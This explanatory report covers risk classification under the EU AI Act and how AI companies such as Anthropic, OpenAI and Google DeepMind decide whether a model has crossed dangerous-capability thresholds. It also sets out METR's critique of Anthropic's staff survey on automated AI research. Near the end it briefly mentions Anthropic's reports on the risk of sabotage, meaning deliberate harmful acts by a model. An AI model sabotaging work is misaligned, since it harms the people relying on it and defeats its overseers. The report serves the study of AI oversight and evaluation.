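Emotion recognition means identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face, voice, heartbeat or way of typing. The European Commission notes serious concerns about its scientific basis, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person doesn't always express an emotion the same way.

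That doubt applies wherever anyone uses the technology, but the Act prohibits emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and generally makes it high-risk everywhere else. The legislators pointed out that workers and pupils have less power than their employers and schools, so they find it hard to object to an intrusive system. This reasoning did not require the legislators to decide whether the technology works. Anyone who uses a permitted system also has to tell the people exposed to it. This duty has applied since August 2026, and Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission published final guidelines on it and other transparency duties in November.

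Call-centre software that detects anger in customers' voices, so that the company can transfer angry customers to a human agent, is high-risk. Using the same software to monitor the agents' moods is prohibited under Article 5. Both voices are on the same call, so the company has to make sure that the software analyses only the customer's.

If unequal power is the reason for the prohibition, the split by setting also looks too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. The draft classifies police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" as only high-risk, although a person whom the police have stopped is no freer to object than an employee. It puts a smartwatch that tells its owner what mood they are in under the same heading, which looks too strict because the owner bought it voluntarily and the classification applies even if nobody else sees the result.

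There are also disputes about what counts as an emotion. Pain and fatigue are physical states, so a camera that watches a lorry driver's face and warns him when he is falling asleep is not emotion recognition. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its news presenters smile, but if the software inferred from the smiles that they were happy, it would be recognising emotions at work, which the Act prohibits. That inference would move the system from no special class to the strictest one, although the camera and most of the code could stay the same. The Commission says that software which detects an "angry attitude" from biometric data is also covered, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by using another word for emotion.

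### Borderline cases, and the complaint about the exit

The draft's most useful examples place two similar systems in different classes and explain why. One pair covers software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter lists the tasks and qualifications and the software only turns them into text, it performs a narrow procedural task and can fall outside the high-risk class. If the software chooses the qualifications itself from a rough description of the job, it is high-risk, because the requirements affect who can get the job and software that learned them from past hiring might repeat old discrimination.

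The road traffic examples are less convincing. Annex III covers safety components used to manage road traffic when a member state has officially identified the operator as critical. The European Commission's draft excludes software that analyses traffic flow and offers insights, but includes software that adjusts traffic lights, which suggests a line between advising and acting. However, the draft also treats a live translation tool for control-room staff and drivers as high-risk, because good communication contributes to safety. The translation tool does not act on the road any more than the analysis software does, and elsewhere the draft excludes systems that are "merely supportive, informational". Informed people could reasonably disagree about whether the translation tool is high-risk.

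Businesses and their advisers have mostly worried about how much the high-risk class covers. The law firm Gowling WLG, in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), called both routes into it "wider in practice than many expect", especially for software used in HR, personal insurance and financial risk scoring. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* that most providers will go wrong on Article 6(3), and that the rule on profiling matters enormously for HR and credit systems. Both firms sell advice on the Act, so they have some reason to stress its difficulty, but the draft guidelines support them.

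The main objection is that the exemption in Article 6(3) is narrower than its opening words suggest. The article begins by exempting any listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, but the Commission holds that only the four conditions count, so a company cannot qualify by separately proving that its system is safe. The Commission also interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Even if an independent audit showed that the ranking program treats applicants more fairly than human recruiters do, the program would still be high-risk.

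This reading makes the class too broad. The best argument for this reading is that providers classify their own products. An authority can check fairly quickly whether a tool ranks people, but to check a general claim that a tool is low-risk, it would have to examine evidence that the provider chose and paid for.

The draft is lenient in places. According to Mondaq, the Commission resisted pressure to interpret the high-risk class broadly, with smart-home devices as the main example. In recruitment, the exemption from that class covers software that handles paperwork, such as scheduling interviews, confirming receipt of applications or checking credentials. It rarely covers software that assesses people, which is likely to disappoint companies that expected it to include low-risk assessment tools.

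### Everything else, and the test for the largest models

The Act imposes light duties or none for systems outside these classes. The provider of a chatbot that arranges interviews must ensure that applicants know they are dealing with AI, and providers of image generators must mark the images in a machine-readable way. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply.

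A scheme based on intended uses largely misses biological tools, as Halstead noted, and the Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Such a scheme also misses a chatbot's dangerous capabilities if the provider never intended anyone to use them. The Commission's original 2021 proposal only had risk classes for AI systems. The Parliament and the Council later added a chapter that regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025).

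Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, test it with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

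A provider can contest the presumption through the procedure in Article 52. For example, a company might do so if it trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations to serve many of Europe's smaller languages and the model did much worse than the leading models at reasoning, programming and biology.

1. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will pass it. It can usually predict this from its training plan, so the notice may be due before the model is finished.
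2. With the notice, it may submit arguments that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the company. Here, it would probably submit test results that compare its model with the leading ones.
3. The Commission decides. If it finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the class.

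The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on criteria such as the model's benchmark results, size and number of users. This would let it cover capable models under the threshold, like the one in Ansari's example. The provider of a model designated this way can ask for a new assessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons.

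The provider of a large model has to convince the Commission that the model should be exempt, whereas the provider of an Annex III system, such as job-applicant software, can decide for itself that the system is not high-risk and wait for an authority to object.

The word "exceptionally" may become a problem. Bertuzzi reported that the threshold is about to cover ordinary models, so good arguments for rebuttal will become common. The European Union's July amendments did not change Articles 51 and 52. If the Commission insists that rebuttals are exceptional, it will impose the strictest duties on models that are not among the most advanced. If it accepts them more readily, it will have to judge the capabilities of many models one at a time, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

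## How often do people applying the same rules reach different classifications?

Under the EU AI Act, most providers classify their own systems, so the Act treats companies equally only if careful people applying its rules usually reach the same classification. Several teams have tested whether they do, but with few participants or with descriptions of the systems that lacked detail.

### Two in five systems left unclear

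The best-known figure is based on a draft of the Act. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (March 2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, classified 106 AI systems that companies used in departments from marketing to accounting.

| Class | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
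| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

Between 18% and 58% of the sample would be high-risk, depending on how the unclear systems were classified. The European Commission had expected 5% to 15%. appliedAI assumed that companies would choose the high-risk class when in doubt, but in its discussions with EU officials, most of the unclear systems looked low-risk.

Unclear classifications were concentrated in certain departments. In accounting and finance, 7 of 10 systems were unclear, compared with 1 of 14 in marketing. Classifications in human resources were also fairly clear, with 9 of 10 systems rated high-risk.

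Many of the unclear cases each depended on a single undefined term. For example, cameras on railway bridges can check passing trains for damage. They belong to neither the train nor the track, so appliedAI could not tell whether they were a "safety component", although missing a fault could cause an accident. Banks must by law look for money laundering, and it was unclear whether they do this "on behalf of" a law enforcement authority. appliedAI listed one bank's system for detecting money laundering as high-risk, but elsewhere used the same activity as an example of an unclear case.

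The rules have changed a lot since then. The final Act added the exit in Article 6(3), and the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that the 2023 classifications do not take it into account. The Act now defines "safety component", and the Commission's draft guidelines provisionally settle some cases that were unclear. For example, appliedAI did not know how to classify software that controls traffic lights, which the draft treats as high-risk for critical operators. The 40% therefore describes a version of the rules that nobody has to apply. The final text may not be clearer overall, because providers now also have to decide whether they qualify for the exit.

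The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 follow-up under the final Act, covers 628 German AI startups and 2,451 of their products and services. Five language models voted on each one's class, using descriptions from public websites, and two human reviewers checked the results. They could not classify 69 startups (11%). Of the other 559, 25% were high-risk, 26% had only transparency duties and 48% were low-risk.

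The fall from 40% to 11% does not show that the rules became four times clearer, because the institute counted each startup by its riskiest product. One clearly high-risk product could determine the classification of a company whose other products were doubtful. The reviewers also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, because the Commission had not yet published guidance on it. Leaving it out removed one of the hardest questions and probably made the high-risk share too large.

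### Agreement that isn't luck

To measure disagreement, several people have to classify the same systems independently, because a team that calls a case "unclear" reports only its own doubt. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) did this in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, applying the 2021 draft of the Act to projects from a German database. Two computer scientists and a lawyer each classified every project alone, then discussed their differences. They concluded that the Act would regulate about 30% of the projects. Only the computer scientists recognised some of the high-risk cases, and only the lawyer recognised others, so a company that asks one kind of expert may miss some.

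The obvious way to report such a comparison is the percentage of cases on which people agree, but this can be misleading. Two reviewers who call nearly everything low-risk will agree most of the time even if they never agree on which systems are dangerous. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two lawyers each classify 100 systems, in two invented samples:

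| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say high-risk | 20 | 1 |
| Both say not high-risk | 60 | 79 |
| Only the first says high-risk | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says high-risk | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 58% | 80.4% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | −0.02 |

In sample A, each lawyer calls 30 systems high-risk. If they did so at random, both would say "high-risk" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and "not high-risk" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so they would agree 58% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. In sample B, each lawyer calls only 11 systems high-risk, and they would agree about 80% of the time by chance. Their 80% agreement is therefore not evidence that they can recognise a high-risk system. This matters for the AI Act because its strictest classes are meant to be small.

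Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, in *Tough Decisions?* (2023), used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which works for more than two people and whose values of 0 and 1 mean the same thing. They asked 16 people, 7 with a legal background and 9 with a technical one, to classify eight short cases under the draft Act. Four were obvious cases that the draft covered, such as a spam filter, and four came from published debates, such as a system that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep him driving longer. Each participant classified four cases unaided and four with a decision tree, a set of questions that leads to a class.

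| Alpha | Unaided | With decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases, legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Obvious cases, technical background | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Obvious cases, everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Hard cases, everyone | 0.23 | 0.09 |

These values are low. Even the lawyers' agreement on the obvious cases was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The decision tree helped people with a technical background on the obvious cases, but on the hard ones agreement fell in both groups. A tree can give people the right questions in the right order, but they may still answer an ambiguous question differently.

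The numbers are too small to conclude much about the tree. Accuracy on the obvious cases rose from 66% to 72%, a difference of two answers out of 32. The researchers themselves listed two possible classes for two of the four hard cases.

Agreement was much higher in the German startup study, where the reviewers' final label matched the language models' label for 501 of 559 startups (89.6%). Chance would produce about 35% agreement, so kappa is 0.84. The figure probably overstates how often independent experts would agree, because the reviewers saw the models' label before they decided, and accepting a label takes less effort than replacing it. The reviewers chose a less strict class than the models in 57 of the 58 mismatches, changing 49 of those startups from high-risk to low-risk.

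### Where practitioners get stuck

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied the people who will often have to classify AI systems. They built a web tool that turns the final Act's rules into a series of questions and tested it with 78 employees of a company with over 100,000 staff. Eleven used it on a real AI project of their own while researchers watched, and 67 used it alone. The study shows where people struggle, but it cannot give an agreement rate because each person classified a different system.

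Some participants were unsure whether their software counted as AI. Participants also had trouble with the term "safety component" because the AI Act defines it differently from the EU's machinery law, so an engineer who knows the machinery law could misapply it without noticing. The hardest question was whether one of 20 EU product laws requires an outside body to assess the product. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with at least one question, and 9 of them named this one.

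People also misread the prohibitions. Several reached the wrong class because they considered how someone might misuse their system, when the question was about its intended purpose. Systems that had many functions or were still in development were hard to classify because nobody could yet say what they were for.

Half of the observed participants who answered a follow-up questionnaire felt confident using the tool alone. Definitions and worked examples were the most popular forms of help, and links to the legal text were the least useful. Only 6 of the 67 clicked to see an expert's contact details, but participants rated having an expert available as the most helpful feature. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified examples, which the Commission's draft guidelines now partly provide.

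### Why the two lowest levels blur

Language models could make classification cheaper. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of how well they do it. One model wrote 339 scenarios, each to fit a class chosen in advance, and another system had to identify the class. It looked up relevant articles of the Act and passed them to a medium-sized language model, which answered in one word.

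| Class | Scenarios | Share of the class it recognised | Share of its labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The system correctly labelled only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios. It applied the "limited" label about 145 times, although only 84 scenarios were limited-risk, so most of its errors were probably minimal-risk systems labelled as limited-risk.

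Davvetas and colleagues attribute this to the law itself. The Act describes prohibited and high-risk systems in detail, but minimal risk is whatever remains. "Limited risk" is the common name for systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must identify themselves. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) leaves limited risk out of its list of levels because legal scholars have argued that it is not a separate one. A recruitment chatbot can both be high-risk and have transparency duties, so a scheme that allows only one label per system forces a choice that the Act does not require.

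The transparency duties are also hard to apply. They depend partly on whether a system interacts directly with people or generates synthetic content, and Schnitzer's participants struggled with both ideas. The appliedAI Institute could not classify an agent that monitors world news because its description did not show whether it wrote summaries or only found articles.

The benchmark itself added some confusion. Davvetas and colleagues tied limited risk to Article 50, on transparency, but also to Article 10, on data governance, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. Their prompt mentioned privacy, potential misuse and civil liberties, which may have led the model to rate harmless systems a level too high. They present the result as a demonstration with a simple set-up, and a stronger model might do much better.

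### Nobody has the answer key

The high-risk duties have not started, and no authority has ruled on most of the cases in these studies, so the researchers had to supply the correct classifications themselves. Hanif and colleagues took theirs from the draft Act and measured accuracy only on the obvious cases. The appliedAI Institute relied on its two reviewers. In the benchmark, a language model wrote each scenario to match its label.

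The studies can therefore show that people differ, but usually not who is right. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since everyone may misread the rules in the same way. For example, a court could later decide that a whole group of systems belongs in a different class from the one every reviewer chose.

It is also unclear whether disagreement will be more or less common in practice than in these studies. Providers know far more about their systems than a reviewer who reads a website, which should remove some doubts. But they also save money if their systems are put in a lower class, an incentive the researchers didn't have. None of these teams had several people classify the same real systems from scratch, under the final Act and with full documentation. A regulator could run that experiment fairly cheaply.

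### Rules that need a second judgment

More examples would reduce some of this disagreement, but part of it comes from how the Act defines risk, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Gasiola and colleagues show that each part of this definition leaves a choice open.

People who estimate the probability of harm have to choose which event they mean. Suppose a program that ranks job applicants wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000 because of their ethnicity. The probability of harm per application is 0.01%, which sounds negligible. If the program handles 100,000 applications a year, the probability that it harms at least one person that year is almost 100%. People also have to choose how to estimate the probability when data are missing. A company that counts only the harms it has recorded will estimate a probability of zero if it keeps no records, so this method gives it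 a reason not to look for harm.

Different kinds of harm have no common unit of severity. An EU court once awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully sent abroad, but nobody has put a similar price on damage to democracy. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with people's rights.

People can also combine probability and severity differently. Suppose system A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harm of 1,000 units, and system B has a 1 in 2 chance of causing a harm of 1 unit. Multiplying gives an expected harm of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so B is riskier. A regulator who looks at severity first would worry about A. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act mostly puts severity first, because it bans practices such as live facial recognition by police regardless of how probable the harm is. They warn of "risk hacking", in which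 a provider picks whichever method gives the lowest result.

The Act's lists prevent much of this disagreement. Ranking job applicants is on the high-risk list however rarely it does harm, so nobody has to estimate the risk. But some rules still require judgment. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, for instance, applies only if a system causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to.

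Experts disagree about Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act. Gasiola and colleagues read its four conditions as signs that a system poses no significant risk, and say that the Act gives no general criteria. On that reading, a harmless tool that meets none of the conditions might still stay out of the high-risk class, but the Commission's draft does not allow this.

### When is a changed system still the same system?

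A classification applies to a particular AI system, which may later change. If a provider makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, the Act treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

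*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a case in which software sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of a respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new way of explaining decisions, while the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider says it is the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a full new assessment.

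Both sides can cite the rule because it does not define how much change "affects compliance." The provider can avoid some of these disputes by describing future updates in the original assessment, but it can hardly foresee an outbreak or what a hospital's engineers will do.

The Act gives even less guidance on whether two systems are the same at a given time. In Ferrario's other example, a vendor offers two face-recognition systems to two airports. They use the same underlying models, passed the same tests and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs much more. The authorities consider them the same product, and the vendor disagrees. The question also matters for safety, because if one copy of the triage software fails, an authority has to decide whether its findings apply to the copies at the eleven other healthcare institutions that bought it. EU law on medical devices has a test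 of "equivalence" for a similar purpose, but the AI Act has none for stand-alone high-risk systems.

Ferrario proposes that two systems count as the same if they have the same function and the same commitments about matters such as accuracy and fairness, and meet those commitments to the same degree. This would make disputes easier to follow, because each side would have to say which condition fails, but it would not always settle them. In the airport case, the result depends on whether speed is one of the commitments, and the vendor and the authorities disagree about that.

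## How do AI companies classify a model when tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability?

The EU AI Act sorts most systems by their intended use. The companies that build the most advanced models also have to decide what each new model can do, under their own safety policies. Their tests are good at showing that a weak model lacks a dangerous capability. Since 2025 the best models have passed many of these tests, and the companies have had to decide whether a pass means that a model has the capability.

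### How a determination works

A company starts from a capability threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic said it would strengthen its protections if a model could fully automate the role of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

A whole job is hard to test, so staff test pieces of it, such as making a program run faster. A model that fails at the pieces can't do the job, so a low score shows that it is below the threshold. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model has reached the threshold, because a researcher also chooses problems, notices mistakes and keeps a project going for months. Once the best models all score near the top, the test is saturated and can't distinguish a model just below the threshold from one well above it.

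Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that the company published with the model that February, describes how it gets from scores to a decision:

1. Staff test several versions of the model from different points in training, including versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse requests. They count the highest score that any version achieves.
2. Specialist teams for biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research each write up their findings.
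3. A separate internal team, called Alignment Stress Testing, criticises the report.
4. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, and the chief executive decide which AI Safety Level (ASL) the model needs. Each level is a package of safeguards, and Opus 4.6 received ASL-3.

Outside experts supply some of the evidence and comment on the results, but they have no vote.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

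OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow the same general plan. The three companies differ on what counts as reaching a threshold, most clearly for AI that does AI research. The table gives their positions as of 2025:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | A model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, or could replace a whole research team at similar cost |
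| First warning | A score too high to rule the threshold out | A set score on automated tests, followed by deeper studies | An "alert" score that the company sets below the threshold |
| Who decides | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group and under the eye of a board committee | Internal safety and compliance councils |

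A model that helps everybody but cannot work alone could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's. OpenAI also has a higher level, "Critical", which a model reaches if, among other things, it lets the company make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. So outsiders learn little from hearing that a model is "below the threshold" for AI research unless they know which company set the threshold.

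None of these bodies is independent of the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to an outside check. It elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trust may ask for an external review of the company's regular Risk Reports, but the blogger Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 edition.

### The stricter class as a precaution

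In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The company had not established that Opus 4 could give a novice significant help with biological weapons, but said it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, chief scientist Jared Kaplan said the company's modelling suggested that such help might be possible.

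This is a precautionary classification, in which the company puts a model in the stricter class because it can't rule out that the model belongs there. OpenAI did the same two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It classified GPT-5's reasoning model the same way in August 2025. That month, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's alert score for help with weapons of mass destruction, and it added safeguards before it knew whether the model had crossed the actual threshold.

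Ruling out a dangerous capability takes much more than a belief that the model probably lacks it, because permitting a dangerous model can be far worse than restricting a harmless one. If the first error is *w* times as bad as the second, and *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, restricting it is better when *p* × *w* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/(1 + *w*). For a company that considers the first error 25 times as bad, restricting the model is better when the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 in 26, or about 4%.

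Precautions in biology are a fairly small burden because the safeguards mostly block a narrow range of requests, and most users never notice them. Treating a model as a possible automated researcher would be a much larger burden for a company if that meant changing how its own staff work.

Outsiders can check little when a company rules out the next level up. In the same release, Anthropic said that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, but readers of the announcement could not see what result would have led it to a different answer. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, with tests that would give early warning of it, before training a model that needed ASL-3. Obsolete found that the May 2025 policy had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but no detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that in October 2024 it had changed how the levels work.

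### Could Claude Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher?

By February 2026, Anthropic faced this problem with its threshold for AI research. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores that the company had set in advance as the limit for easily ruling out the capability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of employees and on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks.

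Sixteen people answered the survey. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI capabilities, described the questions in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements to "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step. The most sceptical answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

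Eleven people chose that answer. Anthropic messaged the five who didn't and concluded that they "had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that it thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that it would be more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly.

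#### What the survey had to support

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used the survey in a longer argument. If Opus 4.6 can't easily replace Anthropic's most junior researchers, it can't automate AI research. Anthropic knows AI research better than other fields and treats it as an early proxy for them, so Opus 4.6 presumably can't automate those either. The risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causes a catastrophe by automating research is therefore very low. METR graded the reasoning for each claim separately from the claim itself:

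| Claim | Reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe by this route is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would still be very low if all AI developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

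METR's most damaging objection is that the answer options were too coarse. Fifteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box as fifteen who each saw a 1% chance. Few people would call a capability ruled out at a 45% chance, and a company that puts its line near 4% shouldn't. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage.

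METR also doubted that staff can judge such things well. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them about 19% slower. METR was especially sceptical of guesses about what someone could get a model to do when the respondents had not used it for long.

Other features of the survey may have pushed answers toward lower risk. Respondents could see from its title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether ASL-4 applied, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Only respondents whose answers implied more risk received follow-up messages. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of those conversations. It rated the leading language, the follow-ups and the small sample as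 minor issues.

METR's last major objection would apply even if the survey had been perfect. An AI that ran every experiment and wrote all the code, while humans chose only the overall direction, would not have fully automated research, but it could speed up AI progress enormously. The danger Anthropic worries about could therefore arise before a model crosses the threshold.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. METR's own tests had shown limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report.

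METR's independence was also limited because Anthropic could veto publication of the review, although it removed nothing. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of the review. One covered the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April, and the other allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, including one about the missing answer.

#### How many dissenters should block a "no"?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had raised a related objection after Anthropic released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Under the rule at that time, a model counted as below the threshold if a majority of surveyed staff thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and a majority thought it made their work less than three times as fast. Greenblatt pointed out that even if only a quarter of staff thought the model could do the job, that would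 be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. A sizeable minority should therefore be enough to keep a model from being classified as below the threshold.

The Opus 4.6 survey shows how much this choice matters. The table applies different rules to its answers, and it counts anyone who did not choose "unlikely" as a dissenter:

| Rule | First answers (5 of 16 dissent) | After follow-up (1 of 16 unresolved) |
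|---|---|---|
| A majority must say "unlikely" | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A quarter or more dissenting blocks a "no" | Not ruled out | Ruled out |
| Any dissent blocks a "no" | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |

The follow-up messages determined the result under Greenblatt's stricter standard but made no difference under a majority rule. A company that adopts his standard would need to question dissenters much more carefully, ideally by having someone outside the company do it.

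The small sample matters less for this purpose than it may seem. If a quarter of all researchers thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them only about 1% of the time. But if 5% thought so, the sample would miss them about 44% of the time, and Anthropic may not have picked its respondents at random.

Greenblatt thought Opus 4.5 was very probably below the threshold, though like METR he relied on evidence from outside the system card, such as its continuity with earlier models. He wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions, survey people who had used the model for at least a week or two, and build test tasks that take a person a week or more. He also thought it would be fairly reasonable for a company to say openly that it can no longer evaluate capabilities well and is making its best guess.

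The closest thing to a reply is in Anthropic's system cards. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage, meaning deliberate harmful acts by the model, for every later, more capable frontier model. These reports would meet the standard that applies above the AI-research threshold, so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". Anthropic prepared one for Opus 4.6. This is partly a precautionary classification, since the company kept its finding that the model was below the threshold but did some of the work required for models above it. This approach makes a wrong finding less harmful, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's point about how to count the votes.

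### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

Anthropic has since adopted a threshold that addresses METR's point about acceleration. The policy in force since July 2026 has a line for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, breaks into two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the increase is plausibly due to AI doing research, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs. By the time it crosses the line, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor what happens inside its own AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

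In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

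#### METR's 11 weeks inside the company

Anthropic invited METR to examine the question directly. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied test scores for released and unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of its findings. Several of them appear in the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI:

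- Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
- On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Faster growth in training compute did not cause the change.
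- Most of the acceleration today probably comes from AI, which still works mainly as an assistant to human researchers.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure METR considers very uncertain.

The estimates in Anthropic's recent system cards are lower than METR's. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. There were three, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A company's own use of a model can therefore change the estimate before anyone outside has seen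 the model.

#### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Writing in a personal capacity, she concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic was slightly more cautious, writing in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The case is close because the best estimate from benchmarks is 1.9 times the old pace, just below 2, and the confidence interval extends well to both sides. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old pace. Anyone who thinks AI alone must double the pace would say "not yet". Cotra's version of the rule requires only that the overall pace has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, so a "yes" is much easier to reach.

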